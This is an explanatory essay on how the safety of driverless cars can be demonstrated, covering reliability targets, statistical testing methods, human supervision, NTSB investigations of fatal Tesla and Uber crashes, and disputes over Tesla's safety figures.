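The best-known reliability target, from civil aviation, is less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. It applies to each kind of failure, not to the aircraft as a whole. The helicopter magazine Vertical and the International Federation of Airworthiness explain how the number came about. In the 1970s there were about four accidents per million flight hours, and about a tenth of them were attributed to the aircraft's own systems, which made four per 10 million hours. The authorities aimed for less than one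 per 10 million. They then assumed that a large aircraft has about 100 kinds of failure that could each cause a fatal accident, and divided the allowance among them, which gave each a limit of one per billion hours.

The billion-hour figure therefore applies to one kind of failure in the aircraft's equipment. It excludes pilot error and the other causes of the remaining nine-tenths of accidents. It also excludes software faults, as Littlewood and Strigini noted in 1993. For software, regulators instead had manufacturers follow a strict development process. Littlewood and Strigini's 2011 article summarised the reasoning in a way some people called a caricature. In that summary, the authorities required a very low failure rate, knew that nobody could prove it, and accepted some other, insufficient method instead. The current American guidance, the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024),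 describes one acceptable way for manufacturers to show that their systems comply and allows others.

IEC 61508, the general industrial standard for electronic safety equipment such as emergency shutdown systems, has four "safety integrity levels". Each level sets a target for how often a system that acts only in an emergency may fail when needed, and a target failure rate per hour for a system that works continuously. Engineers Ireland gives the ranges for both.

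| Figure | What it counts | Rate | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation target | One kind of catastrophic equipment failure | Under 1 per billion flight hours | Software faults, crew errors, other kinds of failure |
| IEC 61508, level 4, continuous use | Dangerous failures of one safety function | 1 per 100 million to 1 billion hours | Hazards that the function was not meant to control |
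| IEC 61508, level 4, emergency use | Failures to act when needed | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 demands | How often emergencies happen |
| For comparison: US drivers, 2025, at 30 mph | Road deaths from all causes | About 1 per 3 million hours | Injuries and damage |

The hourly figures suit parts that wear out. The ILO Encyclopaedia separates random hardware failures from systematic faults, which are mistakes in specification or design that cause a failure whenever certain conditions occur together. IEC 61508 deals with software mainly by recommending stricter engineering practices at each higher level. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, it also recommends statistical testing, while recognising that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate that way. Littlewood and Strigini found it "astonishing" in 2011 that users of the standard still disagreed about what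 following the engineering practices proves. A driverless car's most worrying failures are systematic, such as misjudging what a pedestrian will do, and the hourly figures are least useful for failures of this kind.

### Harm per hour

People put up with chatbots that make mistakes every day. A simple formula helps to explain why they would not accept a similar error rate from a car:

expected harm per hour = decisions per hour × chance of a serious error × chance nobody catches it in time × harm done

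The table fills it in for four cases. The numbers are invented to illustrate the method, except the error rate in the last column, which is set so that the car crashes once every 10,000 hours. At 30 miles an hour, that is about the human rate of one vehicle in a police-reported crash per 301,000 miles.

| | Chat about films | Advice on drug doses | Car with the chatbot's error rate | Car that crashes as often as people do |
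|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions per hour | 20 | 5 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Chance of a serious error in each | 1 in 20 | 1 in 20 | 1 in 20 | 1 in 5 million |
| Chance nobody catches it in time | 1 in 4 | 1 in 4 | 1 in 2 | 1 in 2 |
| Harm if nobody does | $1 | $10,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Expected harm per hour | $0.25 | $625 | $2.5 million | $10 |

A car with the chatbot's error rate would crash 25 times an hour. To drive as well as a person, its chance of a serious error in each decision must be 250,000 times lower than the chatbot's, and even then it would do 40 times as much harm per hour as the film chat. What counts as one decision is arbitrary. Counting ten planning cycles a second would give 36,000 decisions an hour and a much smaller chance of error in each, but the same harm per hour.

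The drug-dose column uses the same chatbot as the film chat, with the same error rate, but the expected harm is 2,500 times higher because of what the chatbot is used for. On these numbers, it could give a wrong dose only about once in 1,250 answers to do no more harm per hour than a human driver. Advice on a drug dose may have more in common with driving than with most chat.

A chatbot's user may have minutes or days to notice a wrong answer before acting on it, while someone in a moving car may have only a second to catch an error. A chatbot can also decline to answer with little risk, whereas a car that stops because it is unsure may be standing in moving traffic. However, the formula doesn't account for how much harder some conversational errors are to detect. A crash is hard to miss, but a plausible wrong answer can go unnoticed for years, so nobody learns how often such errors happen.

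A driving error can also kill someone, which is irreversible, whereas a chatbot user can usually discard a bad paragraph and ask again. People who chat about films have also chosen to use the chatbot, and they are the ones most affected by its mistakes. A passenger has chosen to ride in a driverless taxi, but the pedestrian in front of it hasn't agreed to the risk. The same may be true of someone who takes a wrong dose on a carer's advice.

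### Errors over many steps

In a task with many steps, each step must be much more reliable than the task as a whole. If each of *n* steps succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance that they all succeed is *p* to the power *n*.

| Chance each step goes right | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

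A chatbot that gets 99% of short questions right would be pleasant to talk to, but it would usually fail at a 100-step calculation unless somebody checked its work along the way.

Butler and Finelli applied this to a flight controller that runs ten times a second, or 360,000 times in a ten-hour flight. To keep the chance of any failure during the flight to one in a billion, the chance of failure on each run must be no more than 2.78 in a million billion.

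Their calculation treats every wrong output as a system failure. This is too strict for a car, because a later step can often correct an earlier error. A detector that misses a cyclist in one camera frame usually finds the cyclist in the next, a fraction of a second later. The mistake is more dangerous when it persists, perhaps because the cyclist is wearing dark clothes at night. Extra frames then help much less than they would if the errors were independent. So *p* to the power *n* is a useful warning about long tasks, but it gives a poor estimate of a car's crash rate unless someone also works out how often errors persist and how often the car recovers.

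### Ways to need fewer miles

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers "cannot simply drive their way to safety". They called for other kinds of evidence, for trial services, and for rules that regulators would revise as they learned more. Researchers have since developed several ways to get more evidence from fewer miles.

The easiest option is to count milder outcomes. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a fleet needs about one-seventieth of the miles to test for the same improvement. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) reports that Waymo passed 200 million driverless miles in February 2026. That is enough to test for a 20% reduction in injuries but far too few to test for the same reduction in deaths. Fewer injuries are good evidence of fewer deaths only if the two have similar causes. For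 example, a car might be excellent at avoiding low-speed collisions and still have a rare fault at highway speed.

Simulators and test tracks can make dangerous moments more frequent. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes a method, developed at the University of Michigan, that is based on importance sampling. Suppose that on real roads another driver cuts in dangerously once every 10,000 miles. The simulator stages this once every 10 miles, and each resulting crash counts as one-thousandth of a crash. The estimated crash rate is still right on average, but it takes far less driving to obtain. *TeraSim* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2025) puts the reduction at between a thousandfold and a hundred-thousandfold. If that held for deaths too, 275 million miles would shrink to between 2,750 and 275,000.

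In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used the simulator to test Autoware, a free driving system popular with researchers. They first checked the simulated traffic against real crash records from Michigan, and it produced 2.93 crashes per million miles compared with the real rate of 3.00. Autoware crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate. It passed only 6 of 14 tests of basic skills, and it collided in 79% of the cases where a pedestrian crossed away from a crosswalk. The tests also exposed a fault that made Autoware stop unexpectedly at some roundabouts, which its developers then fixed.

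This is good evidence that simulation can find weaknesses, but weaker evidence that it can prove a good car safe. A system that crashes every 330 miles would crash within days on an ordinary test track, so no one needs importance sampling to reject it. For a car close to the human crash rate, the result would depend on small differences between simulated and real traffic, and on whether the simulator includes the situations the car would handle badly. Littlewood and Strigini made a similar point in 2011. They wrote that faster computers had made it practical to run huge numbers of tests, so the doubt had shifted to whether engineers could trust the test equipment and the program that decides which results are correct.

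The third approach is to combine road miles with the reasons engineers already had to think the car was safe before putting it on the road. The RAND formula ignores those reasons and uses only the miles. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) uses a Bayesian method, in which an assessor states a degree of belief before the test and updates it with the results.

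Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that a car is at least 100 times safer than human drivers, which means odds of 9 to 1. The other 10% could cover many kinds of unsafe car, so Zhao and colleagues assume the kind that is hardest to detect, a car only just worse than human drivers. To be 95% sure that the car is as safe as human drivers, the assessor needs odds of 19 to 1, which are only about 2.1 times higher. That takes 69 million miles without a death, because a car just worse than human drivers would drive that far without a death about 47% of the time. An assessor who starts only 10% sure needs to raise the odds by a factor of 171, which takes 476 million miles without a death, well above RAND's 275 million.

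Zhao and colleagues' method can require many more miles once people have died. Kalra and Paddock's test for a 20% improvement takes 5 billion miles and allows for about 43 deaths. With the same number of deaths, and an assessor who started out 90% sure, Zhao and colleagues would require 79 billion miles.

Much therefore depends on where the 90% comes from. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a car could have a simple backup system, without machine learning, that can bring the car to a safe stop. Engineers could check such a system by established methods. A good track record would also help, but it would have to be long to justify 90%. Littlewood and Strigini showed in 1993 that if a development method has succeeded in all *n* of its earlier projects, an observer with no other information should put the chance of another success at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Reaching 90% takes eight successes out of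 eight, and no company has built eight fleets shown to be 100 times safer than human drivers.

Miles driven without a failure are also weaker evidence of reliability if they resemble each other, as when a car drives the same quiet loop 10,000 times. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) describes an assessor who suspects that successive miles are not independent. Beyond a certain point, more driving without a failure lowers this assessor's confidence, because a perfect record starts to suggest that the tests were too alike.

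With any of these methods, companies still have to put cars on the road before anyone can be sure they are safe. A company can limit the danger by starting with only a few cars, which exposes fewer people to the early risk. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a scheme by Bishop and colleagues called "confidence bootstrapping", in which each period of safe driving justifies a somewhat larger deployment. Some people still bear the early risk, and measuring it does not settle how much of it they should accept.

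### What a software update does to old evidence

All the mileage figures so far hold only if the car stays the same, but companies keep changing the software. An update may fix one fault and introduce another. Littlewood and Strigini warned that there is no upper limit to how much a bad fix can increase the failure rate. For instance, a change that makes a car pass parked vans more readily might also make it more likely to hit cyclists beside them.

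Engineers can sometimes argue that a change to ordinary software affects only one part of the program. That is harder with a neural network, because retraining can alter its behaviour everywhere at once. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) says that tests support a reliability claim only for the version tested, and that data from earlier versions of a learned component are probably unusable. Under this strict rule, a fleet that drove 4 million miles a week would have to keep one version for 69 weeks to reach 275 million miles. If it updated every four weeks, no version would drive more than 16 million miles.

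Insurers have the same difficulty. They normally set prices assuming that a group of drivers changes slowly, but Jang calls each software release "a discontinuous change in the insured risk". His data cover about 116 million Waymo miles in four metropolitan areas, with more than 90% of the miles in three of them. Within each area, the miles are spread thinly over many software versions.

Most updates are probably improvements, so throwing away all the old evidence seems wasteful. Zhao and colleagues calculated how much of it an assessor can keep. They assumed the old version had driven 69 million miles without a death, enough to meet the target under the 90% starting belief. An assessor who is certain that the new version is no worse needs no further miles. One who is 99% sure needs 19 million more, and one who is 80% sure needs about 170 million. The last figure is larger than the old version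 needed because that version already had a strong case before it went on the road. The only case for the new version is the claim that it is no worse, which this assessor thinks has a one-in-five chance of being false.

Moving an unchanged car to new conditions raises a similar problem. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) gives the example of a car that has driven in a city in winter and will now drive there in summer. An assessor is 90% sure that summer is no more dangerous. Even so, a thousand winter driving situations without a failure replace only about 120 in summer. If the car has already handled 200 summer situations without a failure, the first thousand from winter raise the assessor's confidence from 84% to 90%, and more winter driving barely raises it further.

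## Human supervisors and the crashes that tested them, 2016 to 2026

Since nobody could prove in advance that a driverless car was safe, the industry compromised by having a person watch while the machine drove. Test fleets put paid staff behind the wheel, and carmakers sold driver assistance that customers had to supervise themselves. In theory this works very well, because an attentive person can catch nearly all of a mediocre machine's mistakes.

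Google had early doubts about relying on human supervisors. In 2013 it lent employees cars that drove themselves on freeways, told them to keep watching the road, and filmed them. Some put on make-up or played with their phones, and one fell asleep. John Krafcik, by then Waymo's chief executive, told reporters in 2017 that this was why the company had given up on driver assistance and worked only on cars that need no driver. Most of the industry continued to develop driver assistance.

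### Why watching is hard

Psychologists who studied factories and cockpits already knew about this problem. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) observed that designers automate a job because they think the human operator is unreliable, then leave that operator the parts they do not know how to automate. The operator must watch the machine and take over when it fails, and automation makes people worse at both.

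Taking over requires skills that fade without practice, and the operator needs more skill than usual because something has already gone wrong. The operator also needs a sense of what is going on. Plant operators sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but someone who has to act quickly has very little information. Drivers usually have only seconds to respond, while operators in the industrial plants that Bainbridge mainly wrote about might have minutes.

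She wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep visual attention for more than about half an hour on something where very little happens. She relied on experiments that Norman Mackworth began in the 1940s because the Royal Air Force was worried about radar operators missing submarines on long patrols. His volunteers watched a pointer that moved round a blank dial in small jumps once a second, and pressed a key whenever it made a double jump, which happened 12 times in each half-hour. They missed about 15% of the double jumps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter in each of the next three.

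Later researchers found that people watch less carefully when a machine seems dependable, which they call automation complacency. In a 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, volunteers at a flight simulator steered and managed fuel while an automatic system looked for engine faults. They caught about a third of the faults the system missed when its reliability stayed constant, and about four-fifths when its reliability kept changing. Volunteers who only had to watch the engines caught nearly all of the missed faults, so complacency is not inevitable. But a driver with a phone within reach is more like the volunteers who had other tasks and a system whose reliability stayed constant.

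Even a driver who gets a clear request to take over may be slow. Eriksson and Stanton (2017) put 26 people in a simulated car travelling at 70 miles an hour and asked them to resume control when they were ready. They took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, and in the longest case the car would have covered half a mile. There was no emergency, so these times are longer than one would expect in a crisis. But a level 2 car may give no request at all, so the driver first has to notice that something is wrong.

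The table shows how rarely a supervisor needs to intervene as the machine improves. It assumes that the car averages 30 miles an hour and travels 12,000 miles a year, and that every mistake the driver misses leads to a police-reported crash.

| Miles between dangerous mistakes | Time between them | Mistakes per year | Share the driver can miss and still match the human crash rate |
|---|---|---|---|
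| 10 | 20 minutes | 1,200 | 1 in 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 33 hours | 12 | 1 in 300 |
| 10,000 | 333 hours | About 1 | 1 in 30 |
| 100,000 | 3,333 hours | 1 in 8 years | 1 in 3 |

The standard in the last column gets easier to meet as the machine improves, so a better machine doesn't have to mean more crashes. Whether it does depends on how fast the driver's attention falls. If a driver catches 99% of the mistakes made by the machine in the second row, the car crashes once every 100,000 miles. If the machine becomes ten times better but the driver gets bored and catches only 80%, the car crashes once every 50,000 miles. The worst machines to supervise are probably those of middling reliability, because drivers stop paying close attention to them while they still need supervision.

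Bainbridge thought that the most successful automated systems might need the greatest investment in training their operators, because those operators so rarely have to step in. She also held that failures that unfold within a few seconds need a reliable automatic response. If no one can build one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she thought, the process should not be built.

### Williston

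The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that can recommend changes but not require them, investigated three fatal crashes that tested this compromise. The first happened on 7 May 2016 near Williston, Florida. A truck turned left across a divided highway, and a Tesla Model S on Autopilot drove under its trailer at 74 miles an hour, killing the Tesla's driver.

Autopilot had been steering and controlling speed for 37 of the trip's 41 minutes. In that time the car detected the driver's hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds, according to NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017). It displayed seven visual warnings and followed six of them with a chime. The driver touched the wheel often enough to keep the warnings from escalating. He last adjusted the cruising speed 1 minute 51 seconds before the crash and did not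 steer or brake after that.

The car's records contain no sign that it detected the truck. Its automatic emergency brake could recognise vehicles ahead in the same lane but, like other makers' systems at the time, was not built to handle crossing traffic, so the driver had to watch for it. The NTSB calculated from the road's layout that the two drivers could have had up to 10.4 seconds to see each other. The truck driver should have given way, and the police cited him for failing to do so.

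The owner's manual told drivers to keep their hands on the wheel and to use the steering feature only on highways with entry and exit ramps. This road had ordinary junctions, but the software still let the driver turn on Autopilot. Above 45 miles an hour, he could also keep his hands off the wheel for one to five minutes before the first warning.

Two federal agencies investigated the crash and reached different conclusions. NHTSA, which can order recalls, opened an investigation covering 43,781 Teslas and closed it in January 2017 (*Automatic vehicle control systems*, 2017). It found no defect in the design of the crash avoidance systems, since they had worked as intended. NTSB blamed the truck driver's failure to yield and the Tesla driver's inattention, but added that Autopilot's design had allowed the Tesla driver to stop paying attention for so long. It asked six carmakers to restrict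 such systems to the roads they were designed for and, because driving is mainly a visual task, to find a better measure of attention than a hand on the wheel.

Tesla shortened the time before the first warning and locked drivers out of Autopilot after they ignored three warnings, but did not restrict it to suitable roads. In March 2019, another Tesla on Autopilot drove under a crossing truck in Delray Beach, Florida, and its driver died too.

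### Mountain View

On 23 March 2018 Walter Huang, an Apple engineer, was driving to work on US Highway 101 in Mountain View, California, in a Tesla Model X that had been on Autopilot for nearly 19 minutes. Ahead, a carpool exit split off to the left, separated from the main lanes by a paved triangle that ended in a concrete barrier.

Seven seconds before the crash, the car was following another vehicle and began to steer left into the triangle. By four seconds before the crash, it was no longer following anything. The Truth About Cars' *NTSB Report Says Tesla Was Accelerating at Time of Fatal Mountain View Crash* (2018) describes how the car then sped up from 62 to 70.8 miles an hour, as cruise control does when the lane ahead seems clear, and hit the barrier without braking. KQED reported that the car had detected Huang's hands on the wheel for 34 seconds of the last minute, but not in the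 last six seconds.

This was a plainer error by the machine than at Williston, because Autopilot was meant to keep the car in its lane. Huang had received warnings earlier in the drive to hold the wheel, but none as the car headed for the barrier. Todd Humphreys, an engineer quoted in UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Tesla Autopilot System Warned Driver to Put Hands on Wheel*, found the lack of a warning striking, since the radar "must surely have sensed" the reflective metal in front. He may well be right, but driver assistance systems of that period often ignored radar echoes from stationary objects at highway speed, because otherwise they would brake for signs and bridges.

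NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* gives the probable cause as Autopilot's steering error and Huang's failure to respond, probably because he was distracted by a phone game and relied too much on the system. The agency also blamed Tesla's ineffective monitoring of drivers. Soon after the crash, Tesla pointed out that Huang had about five seconds and a clear view of the barrier. It said Autopilot could not prevent every crash but made crashes less likely.

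The road also contributed, because a Toyota Prius had crushed the metal cushion that should have absorbed the impact eleven days earlier. The police had not reported the damage, and the state had not replaced the cushion. The Prius was going faster than the Tesla, but its driver survived with a broken finger and a small tear in the aorta. NTSB's *Addressing Systemic Problems Related to the Timely Repair of Traffic Safety Hardware* (2019) counted at least five collisions with that cushion in the three years before Huang's. Human drivers evidently found the junction confusing too, so it was a poor place to need a driver to take over quickly.

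At a hearing in February 2020, the investigators warned that without better monitoring, Tesla should expect drivers to misuse Autopilot "and the risk for future crashes will remain", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tesla's Autopilot failed distracted driver, report says*. Tesla had still not formally answered the investigators' 2017 recommendations.

### Tempe

Unlike Tesla owners, Uber's operator in Tempe, Arizona, supervised a self-driving system for a living. On the night of 18 March 2018, five days before Huang's crash, she was behind the wheel of a Volvo SUV that Uber had fitted with its own experimental driving system. Elaine Herzberg, 49, was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk, when the car hit her at 39 miles an hour. She became the first pedestrian to die in a collision with a self-driving test car.

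Investigators used Uber's records to reconstruct the last seconds before the crash, and the timeline appears in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Seconds before impact | Speed, mph | Software's label and predicted path | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 6 | 44 | None | Operator looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | 44 | Vehicle, no path | Radar detects Herzberg, about 350 feet away |
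| 5.2 | 45 | Unknown object, standing still | Lidar detects her, and the software treats her as something new |
| 4.2 | 45 | Vehicle, standing still | New label, no movement history |
| 3.9 | 45 | Vehicle, driving along the next lane | Car leaves a bend, 243 feet from the point of impact |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 45 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | History lost at every change |
| 2.6 | 45 | Bicycle, standing still | History lost again |
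| 2.5 | 45 | Bicycle, riding along the next lane | Software sees no conflict |
| 1.5 | 44 | Unknown object, standing still, partly in the car's lane | Software plans to steer round her |
| 1.2 | 43 | Bicycle, in the car's path | Too late to steer round; one-second hold on braking begins |
| About 1 | 43 | Bicycle, in the car's path | Operator looks up |
| 0.2 | 41 | Bicycle, in the car's path | Hold ends, alarm sounds, software plans a gentle slowdown |
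| 0.02 | 39 | None | Operator turns the wheel |

The sensors detected her more than five seconds before the crash, but the software never labelled her a pedestrian, and whenever it changed her label it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. Two positions a second apart are enough to show that something is crossing a road. Without that history, the software treated a newly labelled object as stationary. Once an object had been labelled a "vehicle" or "bicycle" for a moment, the software predicted that it would follow its lane, as vehicles and bicycles usually do. The designers had also not accounted for pedestrians setting out to cross away from a crosswalk, so the software could predict such a crossing only by tracking someone it had consistently labelled a pedestrian.

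Uber's software also delayed hard braking, because its engineers worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. When an emergency called for braking harder than a set limit, the software waited one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. If it could still avoid the collision within its limits after that second, it braked as hard as they allowed. If not, it sounded an alarm and slowed gently, rather than braking hard just to make the collision less severe.

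The delay probably mattered less than people often suppose. By a rough calculation, braking at the maximum permitted force as soon as the emergency began would have cut the impact speed from 39 to about 18 miles an hour. But the software also limited how quickly the braking could build up, so the car would still have hit her at about 35. Most of the time that could have saved her was lost earlier, while the software kept changing how it classified her.

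The Volvo had a factory-fitted backup emergency brake that could detect pedestrians. Uber switched it off whenever its own system was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's walk. The emergency brake prevented a collision in 17 and slowed the car to under 10 miles an hour in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so the brake may have done worse in practice, but in separate tests on a closed course it also avoided a dummy or greatly reduced the speed of impact.

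That left the operator, whose phone was streaming a television programme for the whole trip. She looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving, once for 26.5 seconds on the same stretch of road. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start reacting in time to prevent the crash. The agency named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It also found that drugs may have impaired Herzberg's judgement when she stepped out in front of the car.

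Prosecutors declined to charge Uber, and the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. But Uber had made one person's attention the last line of defence and had done very little to protect it. Until the autumn of 2017 each car carried two people, one to watch the road and one to take notes. Uber then gave both jobs to one person, which let it run more cars. A camera recorded the operators, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings, and usually did so only after someone had reported a problem. Even so, over about ten months they caught 18 operators breaking the phone policy and dismissed nine.

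Uber's self-driving unit had no safety division, no formal safety plan and no dedicated safety manager. Its training course used motorised dummies to prepare operators for people crossing away from crosswalks, so the company expected to meet such pedestrians on the road. Its test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times. The operator had completed it 73 times with the software driving, which gave her repeated experience of uneventful trips.

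After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changed and to brake without the earlier delay. It also left Volvo's emergency braking on and returned to having two people in the car. A new camera system alerted both the operator and a supervisor when the operator looked away for several seconds. None of these changes required a scientific advance. Uber sold the unit to Aurora, another self-driving company, in December 2020.

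### Recall and verdict

Tesla's customers remained the largest group of human supervisors. NHTSA opened another investigation into Autopilot in August 2021 after a series of crashes into parked emergency vehicles. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars, nearly all it had sold in the United States. The recall was a software update that made the warnings more prominent and suspended Autopilot for drivers who repeatedly ignored them. Tesla agreed to the recall but did not accept NHTSA's analysis.

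NHTSA closed the investigation in April 2024 after identifying at least 13 fatal crashes in which drivers' foreseeable misuse of Autopilot appeared to play a part. The agency immediately opened another into whether the recall had worked, because cars with the update were still crashing and because owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it.

Tesla had long avoided losing a case over a death of this kind, sometimes by settling, as it did with Huang's family in April 2024. In August 2025 it lost one before a federal jury in Miami, over a 2019 crash in Key Largo, Florida. The driver had Autopilot on and had bent down to look for a dropped phone when his Tesla ran through the end of a road and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the SUV, and badly injured her boyfriend. The jury held the driver 67% responsible and Tesla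 33%, and ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages.

Tesla called the verdict wrong and said it would appeal. It argued that the driver was speeding with his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control, and that no car in 2019 could have prevented the crash. The jury seems to have accepted much of that, given how it divided the blame. But it rejected the idea that a driver's fault clears the company that sold the system. Crash investigators had been arguing much the same since Williston.

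### Tesla's figures for supervised driving

Tesla's main product in this field is now Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which handles city streets as well as highways. Musk and other executives have said it is up to ten times safer than a human driver.

When NHTSA closed its first Autopilot investigation in 2017, it reported that Teslas crashed almost 40% less often once they had Autopilot's steering feature. Quality Control Systems, a small statistics firm, sued for the data and found that mileage was missing or incomplete for most of the cars. Among the 5,714 with complete records, the crash rate rose 59%. That subset may not have been typical either, so the fair conclusion is that the data never showed whether the feature raised or lowered the crash rate.

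According to Carscoops' *Tesla Says FSD Is 10 Times Safer Than Humans, Senators Want Proof*, Reuters found in 2026 that Tesla had based its newer claim on a comparison of crashes severe enough to set off an airbag in its own cars with crashes of every kind, including minor bumps, in all American cars. The average American car is also much older than the average Tesla and lacks many of its safety features.

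Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that one crash in five sets off an airbag. If only airbag crashes are counted for one driver and all crashes for another, the first will look five times safer even if they are equally safe. Suppose also that drivers crash four times per million miles on ordinary roads and once per million on highways. A driver who does a third of their miles on highways will average 3 crashes per million miles, while an equally skilled driver who does 58% on highways will average about 2.3. If only airbag crashes are counted for the second driver, that driver will look between six and seven times safer. Comparing crashes of the same severity would remove most of this distortion. The rest comes from the difference in road types.

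Tesla defends the system by saying that an attentive driver using it is safer than a driver alone. It also says it counts any crash in which the system was on within five seconds of the impact, even if the software switched off at the last moment. The rule is reasonable, but it doesn't answer the complaint about airbags. Two US senators have asked NHTSA whether it has checked Tesla's claims. In Europe, where the Dutch regulator has approved the system, a Tesla manager told Swedish officials that the system could save 32,000 lives. Carscoops reported that the figure came from American data and assumed that Teslas using the system replaced every vehicle.

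Carmakers must report serious crashes to federal regulators if driver assistance was on within 30 seconds of the impact. Lambert (2026), in *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*, counted nearly 4,000 reports from Tesla, about 85% of the industry's total. That share is little help in judging whose system is safer. Lambert concedes that Tesla's customers probably drive more miles with such systems than any other carmaker's. Tesla's cars also send the company crash data automatically, while some makers may learn of a crash only when a customer complains.

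The bigger obstacle is that Tesla withholds the crash description in 99.9% of its reports as confidential business information, along with the software version and whether the road was within the system's operating limits. GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota withhold almost none of their descriptions. Without the details Tesla withholds, outsiders can't tell whether the software failed or another car ran into the Tesla, or whether a newer version is better than an older one. Lambert has been matching the remaining details, such as the city and the time, to local news reports of fatal crashes. Hill and Parkinson (2026) reported three more matches in November 2026 in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*. These matches show that a system was in use, but usually not that it caused the crash.

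Critics can overreach with the same data. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter hostile to Tesla's claims, reports that airbag crashes in the first nine months of 2026 rose by 186% off the highway, to 414, and by 160% on highways, to 536. It argues that crashes grew faster than miles. This could be partly because drivers are using Full Self-Driving more in cities, which made up 42% of its miles, up from 36% about a year earlier. The crash counts also seem to include Autopilot, while the mileage covers only Full Self-Driving, so the two don't match. Dividing one by the other would imply that city streets have only about 7% more airbag crashes per mile than highways, which is hard to believe.

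Full disclosure would fix many of these problems, but the crash data would still measure the car and its driver together. If a driver brakes before the car runs a red light, there is no crash to report. Suppose the software makes a dangerous mistake once every 5,000 miles and drivers catch all but one in 500. The filings would show one crash per 2.5 million miles, far better than ordinary human driving, but the same car without a driver would crash once every 5,000 miles.

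## Rare situations, missed dates and the Cruise crash, 2018 to 2023

Without a human driver, nobody in the car can catch the software's mistakes. By 2018 test cars could often drive for hours in ordinary traffic without trouble. The remaining problems were mostly unusual events of a great many kinds, and dealing with them took far longer than the industry had planned.

### The long tail

Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, explained why rare events are a problem for self-driving cars in *The Heavy Tail Safety Ceiling* (2018). Developers usually drive until the car meets something it can't handle, fix that, and drive on. This works if a modest number of surprises cause nearly all the trouble, but it works badly if the surprises are "heavy-tailed", meaning there are so many kinds of rare event that a car keeps meeting them, though seldom the same one twice. Each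 fix then barely reduces how often the car meets a surprise, because the event it fixes was unlikely to happen again soon.

Suppose, for illustration, that a car can meet a million kinds of situation, and that each occurs in proportion to 1/rank, so the second most common kind turns up half as often as the most common and the thousandth a thousandth as often. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... is about 7.49 for the first thousand kinds and 14.39 for all million. The thousand most common kinds therefore account for 7.49/14.39, or 52%, of the situations the car meets, and the other 999,000 kinds account for the remaining 48%.

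| Kinds of situation handled | Encounters left over, if frequency follows 1/rank | Encounters left over, if it follows 1/rank² |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 48% | 0.06% |
| 10,000 | 32% | 0.006% |
| 100,000 | 16% | 0.0005% |

In the middle column, every tenfold increase in the number of kinds handled removes another 16 percentage points. If each kind takes the same amount of work, each of these steps takes ten times as much work as the one before. Finding the rare kinds is also slow. After a million encounters, the next one would still have a 15% chance of being a kind the fleet had never met, and after 10 million, a 2.6% chance.

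Nobody has measured how often every kind of road event occurs, and the last column shows how much the answer depends on the choice of 1/rank. The example also treats each kind as a separate problem, so that solving one doesn't help with the next. Real systems do better, because a car that stops for anything solid in its lane doesn't need to tell a mattress from a sofa. Most odd events are also harmless. The example explains how a team can make quick progress for years and then seem to stall, but for these reasons 48% is not an estimate of how often any real car fails.

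Henry Liu and Shuo Feng described a second difficulty in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (2024), which is that even when engineers know about a danger, the data contain few examples of it. A network learns by making small adjustments after each batch of examples, and if one example in a million shows a near-collision, its effect is lost among the rest. More driving adds mostly uneventful miles. One remedy they favour is to concentrate training on the dangerous moments, much as the Michigan simulators do for testing.

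Many other researchers are trying to find or invent such moments, which they call corner cases. In *Navigating the Edge with the State-of-the-Art Insights into Corner Case Identification*, Shimanuki, Nascimento and colleagues (2025) reviewed 110 studies, 87 of which proposed ways to find corner cases, invent them or both. They complain that the leading companies keep most of their methods private, so outsiders can't tell how well the published methods compare with them.

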